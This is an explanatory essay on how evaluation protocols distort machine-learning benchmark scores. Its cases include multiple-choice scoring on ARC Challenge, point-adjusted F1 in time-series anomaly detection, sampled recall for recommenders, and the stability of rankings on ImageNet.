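One question is "Which of these most likely has the greatest mass?", and one of its answers is "puppy". In the first method, which Borchmann calls separation, the prompt contains the question but none of the answers. The software calculates how probable each answer, such as "puppy", is as a continuation and picks the most probable one. It usually adjusts for length, because longer answers tend to be less probable. In the second method, called options, the prompt lists all the answers with letters, and the software compares the probabilities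 of the letters.

Nobody could answer this question reliably under separation. A puppy is the heaviest choice next to a chicken and a lizard, but not next to a horse, and the model is not shown the other animals. Borchmann estimates that 31% of ARC Challenge questions need this kind of comparison, compared with 21% in ARC Easy, an easier companion set. These figures are rough because another language model, GPT-4o, classified the questions.

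Switching from separation to options raised the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B from 64% to 93% on the same questions. That increase is about as large as the share of questions that need a comparison, but Borchmann attributes it only partly to those questions, because seeing the alternatives can help with other questions too.

Several developers seem to have made this switch between model generations without announcing it. Their reports rarely describe the method, so Borchmann reran the models both ways and checked which result matched the published one. This evidence is indirect, but the two methods usually give results at least 20 points apart, so they are hard to confuse. The table compares the published improvements with those in Borchmann's own runs.

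| Older and newer model | Published scores | Both with separation | Both with options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B | 57.4 → 92.9 (+35.5) | 57.4 → 64.2 (+6.8) | 79.6 → 91.3 (+11.7) |
| Mixtral 8x7B, Mixtral 8x22B | 59.7 → 91.3 (+31.6) | 59.9 → 70.7 (+10.8) | 83.3 → 91.8 (+8.5) |
| DeepSeek 67B, DeepSeek V2 | 59.0 → 92.4 (+33.4) | 60.1 → 70.3 (+10.2) | 84.6 → 92.2 (+7.6) |

In each pair, the newer model is better, but the change of method accounts for about two thirds or more of the published improvement. (Borchmann's table labels the published DeepSeek 67B score of 59.0 as "options", apparently by mistake, since it is close to the "separation" result.) The published scores for Mixtral 8x22B and DeepSeek V2 also come from prompts with 25 solved examples, which may account for a little of the difference.

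The problem also affects comparisons between developers. In 2023 Alibaba reported 84.4 for Qwen 14B, while Meta reported 57.4 for the much larger Llama 2 70B. This 27-point gap comes mostly from the difference in scoring method. When both models are scored with options, Qwen leads by 86.6 to 79.6, but when both are scored with separation, Llama leads by 57.4 to 47.3. The section after next covers how often rankings reverse like this.

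Separation was a sensible choice for the models it was first used on, because it works on a model that hasn't been trained to follow instructions and needs no software to find an answer in free text. When the options are listed together, a model may favour whichever comes first. Borchmann still recommends listing them for nearly all multiple-choice tests, partly because people who take such tests see all the options too.

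### Does the layout of a prompt matter?

Two teams that both list the options can still lay out their prompts differently. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) tested layout changes that don't alter the meaning. The researchers' program generated formats by varying capital letters, spacing, the punctuation between a label and its text, and the numbering of options. One format might begin with "Passage:" and another with "PASSAGE" and a dash. For each of 53 tasks, the researchers compared ten formats while keeping the instructions and the solved examples the same.

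The spread is the accuracy with the best format minus the accuracy with the worst. The median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76, for LLaMA-2-13B. Using larger models, adding more solved examples or training models to follow instructions did not remove the effect. GPT-3.5, a commercial model from OpenAI, had a median spread of 6.4 points. A format that suited one model often did not suit another, so using the same format for all of them did not guarantee a fair comparison.

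A spread compares the highest and lowest scores, so it will usually exceed the difference between two formats that researchers happen to pick. Much of the spread may also come from the scoring method. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on the same questions in 12 prompt templates. It scored the answers first with conventional rules and then with a language model that judged whether each answer was correct. On ARC Challenge, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the language model as judge, the standard deviation was half a point.

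The conventional rule on ARC Challenge used answer probabilities, whereas the judge read answers that the model had written out. The experiment therefore changed both how the model answered and how strictly the software marked the answers. But a result from MATH, the collection of competition problems, supports Hua and colleagues' explanation. The conventional rule there could recognise equivalent formulas, and its rankings were about as stable as the judge's. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) also supports the explanation, finding that across 140,000 answers from four models, much of the difference between formats depended on whether software could extract an answer at all.

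Average scores can stay stable even when individual answers change. When people marked a sample of the answers in Hua and colleagues' study, the verdict was the same across all 12 templates for 73% of the questions, but for only 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Gains on some questions evidently cancelled out losses on others. This is a problem for studies of which questions a model gets wrong, though not for comparisons of average scores.

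Layout alone seems to have little effect on more recent models' scores. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the prompts of six multiple-choice benchmarks and recorded the largest drop in score from each type of change. For added spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt, that drop averaged 1.9 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.8 for GPT-5, but 21.6 for the small Llama 3.1 8B. Romanou and colleagues nevertheless conclude that leading commercial models are about as sensitive to prompt changes as open ones, largely because typos and other damage to words lowered almost every model's score by a similar amount. Sensitivity to typos is relevant to a model's reliability in use, but few researchers introduce typos when they run a benchmark.

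Wording is more of a concern. The worst paraphrase lowered GPT-5's score by 5.7 points, but Claude's by only 0.4. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which may have made it more sensitive to wording. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found that changing the prompt had no significant effect on GPT-5's accuracy on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. Its accuracy stayed near 99% whether the prompt gave no instructions, told it to act as an expert, or restricted the form of its answer. A score that high leaves little room for variation, but the smaller models in the study showed no significant effect either.

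Evaluation software that does not fit the model can still produce large errors. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks using ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. One benchmark's software stopped each answer at the first line break. This works for models that answer in one line, but Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning first, so the software cut it off before it reached an answer. Letting it finish and then removing the reasoning from the text raised its score by 85.9 percentage points.

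Such cases are unusual. When Berriche and colleagues changed only the rule that extracts an answer from a model's text, scores changed by up to 79.7 points, but the median change among affected models was 1.3. Switching from probabilities to written answers changed scores by up to 40.9 points, with a median of 2.8. So two recent scores from different protocols will often be close to comparable, but a reader who sees only the scores can't tell which pairs are the exceptions.

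### Comparable scores for the wrong quantity

In most of these cases, as with Heron and Wren, a hidden difference between protocols makes the scores incomparable. When everyone uses the same protocol, the scores are comparable, but they may still measure something other than what researchers think they measure.

Research on image captions has an example of this second failure. The field's usual software for ROUGE-L came from Microsoft, and it computes a different score from the standard F1. The general formula is

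Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

This is the F1 score when β = 1. A higher β gives recall more weight, and Microsoft's package sets β to 1.2. Grusky traced the 1.2 through the code's history and concluded that the programmer had confused two settings in the original script, one of which was 1.2 and belonged to a different ROUGE variant. Nearly every paper on image captions now reports the package's score.

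Captioning papers share the error, so their ROUGE-L scores are still comparable with one another if nothing else differs. But the error could favour the wrong system. In an invented example, system A has a precision of 60% and a recall of 40%, while system B has 42% and 54%. A leads on the F1 score by 48.0 to 47.3, but B leads on Microsoft's version by 48.3 to 46.3. The real effect on rankings may be small, since most systems probably differ less in their balance of precision and recall. There could be good reasons to favour recall in captions, but nobody appears to have chosen 1.2 for such a reason.

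The two failures need different remedies. An author can fix a hidden difference by reporting the settings and rerunning the baseline. Full disclosure would not have helped with the captions, because every paper would have disclosed the same 1.2 and every rerun would have confirmed the published score. Someone has to ask whether the score is valid, meaning whether it measures what researchers say it does. Post offers SacreBLEU as a way to make BLEU scores comparable, but does not claim that BLEU measures translation quality well. An author who is alone in correcting a shared error also faces the problem of the dozen baselines.

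ARC Challenge has had both problems. While most developers used separation, their scores were broadly comparable, but the questions looked much harder for language models than they were. Borchmann found that separation had also distorted results on Social IQa, a test of common sense about social situations. Other researchers had cited the poor results as evidence that language models lack social intelligence, yet the best models came within about 5 points of people when they could see all the options. The developers who switched to options on ARC Challenge adopted a more valid test, but because they didn't mention the switch, their new scores looked comparable with the old ones when they were not.

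## Can a standard scoring rule mislead a field for years?

The stray 1.2 in the captioning software probably did little harm to rankings, but two other shared rules have done more. In anomaly detection, random alarms score higher than most published methods under a popular rule. In research on recommender systems, a shortcut can reverse the ranking of two systems. Both rules began as sensible answers to practical problems.

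### One alarm is enough

A time series is a sequence of measurements over time, such as the number of orders a website receives each minute. An anomaly detector scores how unusual each point looks and raises an alarm wherever the score passes a threshold. People have labelled the true anomalies, which usually span unbroken stretches of points. Precision is the share of alarms that fall on anomalous points, recall is the share of anomalous points that get an alarm, and F1 combines the two, as it does for ROUGE.

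Xu, Chen and colleagues (2018) built a detector for the business figures of a large internet company in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection via Variational Auto-Encoder for Seasonal KPIs in Web Applications*. They thought scoring every point separately did not suit the engineers receiving the alerts. An engineer needs one alert to start investigating, and gains little if the detector also flags the next fifty minutes. They wrote that an alert anywhere in an anomalous stretch would do, "if the delay is not too long". Other researchers had proposed metrics for this, but most had not caught on, probably because they were too complicated.

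Xu and colleagues therefore used a simpler rule, now known as point adjustment. If the detector flags any point in an anomalous stretch, every point in that stretch counts as flagged. Points outside these stretches are scored as usual. Because the rule does not account for how late the alarm came, Xu and colleagues also reported the average delay.

Their illustration has ten points, including six anomalous ones in two stretches of three. The detector flags two points in the first stretch and none in the second, and it raises two false alarms. Without adjustment, precision is 2/4, recall is 2/6 and F1 is 0.40. With adjustment, precision is 3/5, recall is 3/6 and F1 is 0.55. The effect is modest because the stretches are short.

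### What random alarms score

Suppose a detector ignores the data and flags each point with probability *p*. It misses a stretch of *L* points only if it stays silent *L* times in a row, which has probability (1 − *p*)^*L*. Its chance of catching the stretch is therefore

R = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*

If all stretches have the same length, R is also the detector's expected recall under point adjustment. When a share *a* of all points is anomalous, its precision is approximately

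P = *a*R / (*a*R + (1 − *a*)*p*)

*Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay function* (Gim and Min, 2023) derives the same two formulas in terms of the detector's threshold.

Suppose a series has 10,000 points, 1,000 of them anomalous, in ten stretches of 100. A detector that flags each point independently with probability *p* = 0.02 raises about 200 alarms, 20 on anomalous points and 180 elsewhere. Without adjustment, its precision is 20/200, its recall is 20/1,000 and its F1 is about 0.03. With adjustment, a single alarm in a stretch counts as detecting all 100 points. Each stretch has a 1 − 0.98^100, or about 0.87, chance of containing an alarm, so on average about 867 anomalous points count as detected instead of 20, while the false alarms stay at 180. Precision rises to 867/1,047, or 0.83, and F1 to about 0.85.

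The jump comes from an asymmetry. One lucky alarm turns into 100 correct ones, but a false alarm remains a single false alarm.

By contrast, a hypothetical working detector finds eight of the ten stretches and flags 70 points in each. It also wrongly flags 180 points, in three unbroken runs of 60.

| Scoring rule | Random alarms | Working detector |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on separate points | 0.03 | 0.64 |
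| F1 with point adjustment | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| F1 with each stretch or run of false alarms counted once | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Point adjustment puts the random detector ahead. The last row shows that counting each anomalous stretch once avoids this while preserving the rule's aim. A single alert still earns credit, as Xu and colleagues wanted, but a long stretch no longer outweighs dozens of false alarms.

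How much the rule inflates the score of random alarms depends on the share of points that are anomalous and the length of the anomalous stretches. With 10% of points anomalous and the most favourable *p*, the random detector reaches an F1 of about 0.52 if the stretches are 10 points long, 0.86 if they are 100 and 0.97 if they are 1,000. If only 1% of points are anomalous, its best F1 with stretches of 100 is just under 0.5. In the three datasets that Xu and colleagues used, between 0.4% and 1.5% of points were anomalous. Later benchmarks have much higher shares and often very long stretches, so the rule probably became more misleading when other researchers applied it to them.

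### Random scores against published methods

*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2022) compared seven published methods with random scores and an untrained neural network whose weights were random, on the five most widely used benchmarks. SWaT and WADI come from water-treatment and water-distribution test plants, MSL and SMAP from NASA spacecraft, and SMD from computer servers. Kim and colleagues used the methods' best published or officially reproduced results where these existed and ran the rest themselves.

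| Dataset | Random, adjusted | Best of seven, adjusted | Random, unadjusted | Untrained network, unadjusted | Best of seven, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 0.969 | 0.935 | 0.216 | 0.789 | 0.810 |
| WADI | 0.965 | 0.855 | 0.109 | 0.331 | 0.570 |
| MSL | 0.931 | 0.927 | 0.190 | 0.236 | 0.217 |
| SMAP | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.227 | 0.229 | 0.333 |
| SMD | 0.804 | 0.944 | 0.080 | 0.466 | 0.529 |

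With point adjustment, random scores beat every published method on four of the five datasets. The exception, SMD, fits the formula because its anomalous stretches average only 90 points, compared with hundreds or thousands in the other datasets, and it has the lowest share of anomalous points.

In the unadjusted columns, a detector that flags every point gets an F1 of 0.190 on MSL, and the best of the seven methods reached only 0.217. The untrained network did better than that. It can detect anomalies because its output is close to zero, so its anomaly score is roughly the size of the input, and many anomalies are spikes. Readers could not see how weak the unadjusted results were from papers that reported only adjusted scores on MSL, which were all around 0.7 to 0.9.

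The adjustment seems to change the order of real methods as well as inflate their scores, so adjusted scores may be unreliable even for comparing methods. Kim and colleagues compared the rankings with and without adjustment using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.07 on SWaT and 0.43 on WADI. These figures are rough because few methods had published both scores. Unadjusted scores are also imperfect, because some points labelled anomalous look normal, and a detector that ignores them loses marks unfairly.

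Gim and Min found a clearer case in AnomalyTrans, a 2022 model. With adjustment, it had the highest F1 of the four detectors they compared on each of three datasets, including 0.917 on SWaT. Without adjustment, its F1 matched that of random scores to three decimal places on all three. On SWaT, an older method, USAD, scored only 0.548 with adjustment, but without adjustment it scored 0.739 against 0.217 for AnomalyTrans. Gim and Min's random detector scored 0.453 on SWaT with adjustment, lower than Kim and colleagues' random detector, probably because Gim and Min set the threshold differently.

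### After the critique

Kim and colleagues proposed an additional scoring rule, PA%K, which credits a whole stretch only if the detector flagged more than K% of its points. K = 0 gives point adjustment and K = 100 gives ordinary scoring, and authors can average over all values of K instead of picking one. On SWaT this average was 0.88 for a trained network and 0.41 for random scores. In the example above, K = 20 would leave the working detector at 0.81 and return the random one to about 0.03.

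Later papers responded in different ways:

- *Time Series Anomaly Detection using Diffusion-based Models* (2023) evaluates with PA%K because point adjustment overestimates performance.
- *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024) observes that most methods still use point adjustment. It cites the result on random scores and reports F1 with point adjustment, with PA%K and with neither.
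- *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026), from July of that year, still lists point-adjusted F1 among three "widely adopted" metrics. It warns that the metric can overestimate performance and reports the other two as well.

Kim and colleagues asked researchers to report the old, adjusted score next to a new one, which keeps a link to earlier results. The harm comes from relying on the adjusted score alone, and nobody appears to have counted how many papers still do. *Unsupervised anomaly detection in time-series* (Mejri, Lopez-Fuentes and colleagues, 2022) notes that some papers applied the adjustment and others ignored it, which contributed to large differences in published results. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (Sørbø and Ruocco, 2023) gives an example prediction that scores 0.17 without adjustment and 0.95 with it, and adds that most papers give very little attention to the choice of metric.

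The old rule's purpose is also still defensible. Gim and Min, who work at Kakao, a Korean internet company that uses such detectors, object that PA%K gives a low score to the alert an operator wants most. In one of their examples, a detector that flags an anomaly once, as soon as it begins, scores 0.93 under point adjustment but 0.22 under PA%K. Both rules give 0.93 to a detector that starts late and then flags several points. Gim and Min's own rule gives less credit for detecting an anomaly the later the first alarm comes.

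Their complaint about delay concerns a condition in the original rule. Xu and colleagues accepted a single alert if it came soon enough, and they measured how soon it came. Later descriptions of the rule, including the one in *Detecting the Undetectable*, omit this condition. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025) gives examples in which recall under the rule is 1 no matter where the alarms fall in the stretch. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024), which defends point adjustment as close to industrial practice, adds one version that ignores the length of a stretch and another that limits the permitted delay. These versions keep the engineers' original requirement and remove much of the inflation.

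### Do the replacements resist random scores?

In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (July 2026) tested eleven replacement metrics, partly because most of the evidence for them came from the people who had proposed them. The tests mainly used 250 series from the UCR Anomaly Archive, each with one anomaly. Lyu scored several kinds of detector that use no information about the anomaly, such as pure noise, a random walk and a single spike in a random place. An attempt by one of these detectors succeeded if it reached 90% of the best score from six real detectors.

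A single attempt rarely succeeded, but researchers often run a method several times with different random seeds, and some may report only the best run. Lyu therefore also measured how often the best of *N* random attempts succeeded.

| Metric | 1 attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation-F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| PA%K, K = 20 | 1% | 4% | 7% |

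Affiliation-F1 gives credit for alarms near an anomaly, and a typical random attempt already scores 0.68. With 41 attempts, random scores succeeded on more series under affiliation-F1 than under point adjustment, where they succeeded on about 76%.

The two VUS metrics come from the same software package and both allow some leeway around each anomaly, but luck affects VUS-ROC much more than VUS-PR. VUS-ROC builds on AUC, which here compares anomalous points with normal ones. Random scores average 0.5 on ordinary AUC, but when a series has only one short anomaly, individual results can fall far above or below that, and the best of many attempts can be very high. VUS-PR builds on precision. A random detector's precision stays close to the share of anomalous points, typically 0.34% in this archive, so taking the best of many attempts raises the score little.

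The arithmetic is similar to that for the long stretches. If an attempt succeeds with probability *q*, at least one of *N* independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*. With *q* = 0.11 and *N* = 41, this is 99%, close to the result for affiliation-F1. With *q* = 0.02, it would be 56%, far above the 8% for VUS-PR. The few successes under VUS-PR must therefore be concentrated on a small number of series, and random scores have almost no chance on the rest.

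Every metric was vulnerable to random attempts on at least one benchmark. On the NAB benchmark, the best of 41 random attempts succeeded under VUS-PR on 25% of the series. On SMD, where the real detectors were strong, random attempts seldom succeeded under any of the four metrics in the table. Lyu calls picking the best seed endemic in machine learning but doesn't measure how common it is. Making 41 attempts is also an extreme case. For papers that report a single run or an average, the replacement metrics fixed the original problem.

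A more general remedy is to subtract what chance would achieve. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) borrows a correction from research on clustering:

adjusted score = (score − expected random score) / (maximum score − expected random score)

A random detector then averages 0 and a perfect one gets 1. If point-adjusted F1 had come with this correction, the working detector in the example would have scored (0.81 − 0.85)/(1 − 0.85), or about −0.27. Its developers would have seen at once that the metric was flawed.

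### A contest against 100 random items

The other rule concerns systems that recommend products, films or songs. To test one offline, researchers hide the item a user chose next and have the system rank the catalogue for that user. Recall@20 is the share of tests in which the hidden item ranks in the top 20. In the sampled version, the system ranks the hidden item against only a small random selection of other items, often 100.

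Researchers originally used sampling to save computation. Hidasi and Czapp (2023), in *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems*, trace the practice to a change of metrics about a decade earlier, when researchers moved from testing how well a system predicted users' ratings to testing how well it ranked items. Predicting ratings takes only a few calculations per test, while ranking a whole catalogue takes one for every item. Sampling avoids nearly all of these calculations.

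It also makes the test much easier. Let the catalogue hold *n* items and let the hidden item be in place *r* in the full ranking, so *r* − 1 items rank above it. The test draws *s* of the other *n* − 1 items at random. The hidden item makes the top *k* if at most *k* − 1 of the drawn items rank above it, which has probability

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ⁻¹ C(*r* − 1, *i*) × C(*n* − *r*, *s* − *i*) / C(*n* − 1, *s*)

where C(*x*, *y*) is the number of ways to choose *y* items from *x*.

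Suppose the hidden item ranks 1,490th of 10,000. A real user, who sees 20 recommendations, would never be shown it. But only about 15% of the catalogue ranks above it, so a draw of 100 items contains about 15 that beat it, with a standard deviation of about 3.5, and it finishes around 16th. It misses the top 20 only if at least 20 items beat it, which happens less than 10% of the time. An item ranked 14,878th in a catalogue of 100,000 has about the same chance, because only the proportion of items ranked above it matters.

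Recall@20 against 100 random items therefore measures roughly how often the hidden item is in the top fifth of the catalogue. A system can be better than another at this but worse at putting the item in the top 20. In a hypothetical catalogue of 10,000 items, system A ranks the hidden item in the top 20 in 30% of tests and around 3,000th in the rest. System B ranks it in the top 20 in 20% of tests and around 500th in the rest. A is the better recommender for anyone who looks at 20 items, but against 100 random items it scores about 31%, while B scores nearly 100%.

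Krichene and Rendle had analysed this bias in 2020 and warned that it could affect comparisons between systems. Other teams then showed that it changed the order of models in practice, and Hidasi and Czapp confirmed this on data from online shops. On the Coveo dataset, one model led another by 8.1% in recall@20 when both ranked the full catalogue of about 11,000 items, but trailed by 4.7% with 100 random items. On another dataset, a 14.3% lead shrank to 1.5%. On a third, the true ranking put one of three models far behind the other two, but sampling put it first. Hidasi and Czapp chose these models to demonstrate the effect, so the examples don't show how often it happens.

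Some researchers draw the 100 items in proportion to popularity, because systems tend to rank popular items highly, which makes them harder for the test item to outrank. Hidasi and Czapp found that this helps but does not recover the test item's true rank.

### The BERT4Rec replication

BERT4Rec, a 2019 recommender, adapts the language model BERT by treating items as words and a user's history as a sentence. The BERT4Rec paper reported that the model beat SASRec, an earlier recommender, on four datasets, using sampled metrics with 100 items drawn by popularity.

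Petrov and Macdonald (2022), in *A Systematic Review and Replicability Study of BERT4Rec for Sequential Recommendation*, went through 370 papers that cited BERT4Rec to see whether later research agreed. They found 40 peer-reviewed papers that compared it with SASRec, in 134 comparisons. BERT4Rec won 86, SASRec won 32 and 16 were ties. They considered averaging the size of the differences but counted wins instead, partly because the papers had sampled items in different ways.

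They then tried to reproduce the original scores. They knew that sampled metrics can lead to wrong comparisons and said so in their own paper. But the original paper had published only sampled scores, which a score from a full ranking could neither confirm nor contradict. So they used the sampled metric for the replication, reported full rankings next to it, and dropped the sampled metric wherever they did not need to compare with the original.

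Scoring against a sample of items can give very different results from scoring against the whole catalogue. On MovieLens-1M, a set of film ratings, their best version of BERT4Rec put the right film in the top ten 69.8% of the time against sampled films, almost exactly the 69.7% in the original paper, but only 28.2% of the time against the whole catalogue. On Steam, a video game dataset, one public version of BERT4Rec did worse than a simple older method on sampled recall@10 (0.23 to 0.35) but better on the full ranking (0.074 to 0.040).

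Petrov and Macdonald attribute the conflicting results in the literature mostly to undertrained copies of BERT4Rec rather than to sampling. By default, the original code stopped training too early, and it needed up to 30 times longer to reach the published scores. The original claim was based on sampled metrics, but it largely held up. On all four datasets, the best version of BERT4Rec beat SASRec on both sampled and full metrics.

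### Were the rules locked in?

On the four tests of lock-in, neither rule was purely arbitrary. Point adjustment was justified by what the test was supposed to measure. Sampling was justified only as a way to reduce computation, which has no bearing on whether the score is valid. There is good evidence of copying in both fields. Kim and colleagues describe point adjustment as a fundamental step in evaluation by 2022, and Hidasi and Czapp report that later papers adopted flawed setups without questioning them.

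Many users of point adjustment may not have known how badly it failed until the critique in 2022, so its use in the four years before then looks more like an unnoticed error than lock-in. Afterwards, anyone with a detector's stored scores could easily compute PA%K. Comparing with earlier methods was harder because their papers often gave only adjusted F1. *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* used published scores where they existed and reran the other methods. Several later papers added new metrics while keeping point adjustment, so it seems to have been locked in as something to report, but less firmly as the basis for conclusions.

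Sampled ranking is the stronger case. Researchers had known about the better alternative, full ranking, from the start. Hidasi and Czapp ranked 172,756 items for each of 887,369 tests in 205 seconds on one graphics processor. They add that even before such processors, optimised code could rank the public datasets of the time in a few minutes. Yet their examples of well-cited papers that use sampling date from 2017 to 2022, with the latest appearing two years after Krichene and Rendle's analysis.

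The remaining work is retraining the baselines, as with the dozen baselines in the first section. Computing a full ranking requires the trained model, so a published score isn't enough. Petrov and Macdonald's own version of BERT4Rec took almost 33 hours to train on the Steam dataset. But for researchers who retrain their baselines anyway, the full ranking adds only minutes.

Point adjustment and sampled ranking could both change conclusions, though the evidence is stronger for point adjustment. Random scores beat every published method on four standard benchmarks under that rule, so a high adjusted F1 on those benchmarks was not evidence of skill. Researchers have shown that sampled ranking can reverse the order of particular models, but the one famous result that Petrov and Macdonald checked still held.

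## Do rankings survive a change of protocol?

A test can give every method the wrong score and still rank the methods correctly. This is the best defence of inherited protocols, since most papers only need to show that a new method beats an old one. The evidence that rankings survive a change of protocol is good for image classifiers but much weaker for summarisation metrics and safety tests.

### When a protocol effect cancels

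The score of method *i* under protocol *j* can be split into four parts:

Yᵢⱼ = μ + mᵢ + pⱼ + cᵢⱼ

Here μ is the average over all the methods and protocols, mᵢ is how much better or worse than average the method is, and pⱼ is how much the protocol raises or lowers scores in general. The last part, cᵢⱼ, is the interaction, meaning how well this protocol happens to suit this method. Random error comes on top. The lead of method A over method B under protocol *j* is then

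Y_Aj − Y_Bj = (m_A − m_B) + (c_Aj − c_Bj)

The protocol effect pⱼ has dropped out, so it can't change the order however large it is. The order reverses only if the interaction favours B by more than A's average lead.

Heron and Wren, the two invented models from the first section, show both cases.

| | First protocol | Second protocol, no interaction | Second protocol, with interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
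| Heron | 72 | 64 | 64 |
| Wren | 68 | 60 | 66 |
| Heron's lead | +4 | +4 | −2 |

With the interaction, Heron averages 68 over the two protocols and Wren averages 67, a lead of 1 point for Heron. The interaction adds 3 points to that lead under the first protocol and subtracts 3 under the second. Which one is better on average also depends on which protocols are averaged, so when interactions are large there may be no single correct ranking.

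### New images, same order

ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, was the central benchmark for image recognition in the 2010s. Researchers had competed on the same test images for almost a decade when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by repeating the original procedure. They took 10,000 photographs from the same website and a similar period, and had crowd workers check them under closely matched instructions. They also built a new 2,000-image test set for CIFAR-10.

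Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Yet the order hardly changed. AlexNet, the network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, ranked 64th on both the original and new ImageNet test sets, and the widely used ResNet-152 ranked 21st on both. Some of the top models changed places, but they had been nearly tied. The original leader dropped to third, and the fourth-place model, which had been 0.4 points behind it, moved up to first.

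Chance alone can produce swaps like that. Suppose two models truly differ by 0.4 points, and exactly one of them is right on 10% of images. On 10,000 images, the measured gap has a standard error of about 0.32 points, so the worse model comes out ahead roughly one time in ten. If the true gap were 4 points, this would almost never happen.

Recht and colleagues also built three versions of the new ImageNet test set from the same pool of photographs. All the labels were correct, and the versions differed only in how often the crowd workers had picked the photographs as examples of their class.

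| Photographs chosen | Average share of workers who picked them | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At random from those with at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often picked in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

A selection rule that few readers would notice moved accuracy by 14 points, about the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks developed after AlexNet. In all three versions, the new scores were still close to a linear function of the old ones. This is the clearest case of a protocol change that has a large effect on scores but one that varies little from model to model.

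Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how this could come about. Each classifier has a skill *s*, and the difficulty of the images follows a normal distribution with mean *d* and standard deviation σ. The expected accuracy is

Φ((*s* − *d*) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take two classifiers with skills of 1 and 0.5, and let σ be 1. If the mean difficulty rises from 0 to 0.5, their accuracies fall from 76% and 64% to 64% and 50%. The lead grows from 12 to 14 points, which is technically an interaction, but one that can only stretch or shrink the gaps. The more skilled classifier comes first on every possible test. The model guarantees this by assuming that an image is equally difficult for every classifier, and that assumption is what a defender of conventions has to justify in each new field.

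### A deliberately different dataset

The rebuilt test set was still a close copy of ImageNet, and most of the models had been trained on ImageNet itself. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) made a much larger change in *ImageNot*, building a dataset of the same size with 1,000 classes unrelated to ImageNet's. Software matched web images to the classes by their captions, and nobody checked the labels. They trained nine well-known network designs on it from scratch, from AlexNet to recent ones. Because they knew which order to expect, they fixed the tuning budget in advance to avoid nudging any design into its expected place.

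The nine designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Their accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, so the best design was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet, the least accurate, on both datasets. The designs' improvements over AlexNet on the two datasets were almost perfectly correlated (0.99).

Classifiers can keep the same ranking even when many test labels are wrong. Suppose 30% of the labels were wrong at random. With 1,000 classes, a classifier would almost never match a wrong label, so accuracies of 85% and 57% would fall to about 60% and 40%, leaving the order unchanged. These figures happen to be close to the ImageNot scores, though Salaudeen and Hardt attribute the drop to more varied images as well as wrong labels. The calculation holds only if the labeling errors are unrelated to the classifiers being compared.

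The nine designs were milestones from a decade of research, and most were far apart in performance. Where they were close, their order was less certain. When Salaudeen and Hardt retrained the designs on the small CIFAR-10 dataset, most of the best ones had overlapping error bars. They also cite earlier work by Kornblith and colleagues in which ImageNet rankings did not carry over cleanly to some small, older datasets.

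The pattern is similar when the scoring changes. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that ImageNet rankings are largely the same whether a classifier gets one guess or five, or gets credit for any of several acceptable labels. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) collected better labels for the test images and found that accuracy on the old and new labels agreed closely among the weaker half of its models. But the two agreed less closely among the best models, which are the ones that new papers need to compare.

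### Does repeated use spoil a test?

Researchers who try many versions of a method on the same test may keep whichever one happens to suit those test items. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), looked for this in 120 contests on Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions. Kaggle splits each contest's test set into a public part and a private part. Entrants see their public score after every submission, but the winner is decided by the private score, which is revealed only at the end.

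In 33 of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, public and private scores were nearly equal. Even the largest contest, with more than 35,000 submissions, showed no large overfitting effect. The top tenth of submissions showed some signs of overfitting, typically less than 1 point. The exceptions were mostly contests whose test sets were very small or had not been split at random into public and private parts.

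This is good evidence that years of reuse need not ruin a benchmark, but it is only indirect evidence about rankings. Roelofs and colleagues chose not to study rank changes, because noise alone can reorder entries when many are nearly tied. The two parts of a Kaggle test also share a metric and usually come from the same random draw, so comparing them tests a change of items with the rest of the protocol held constant.

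### Rankings as the main product

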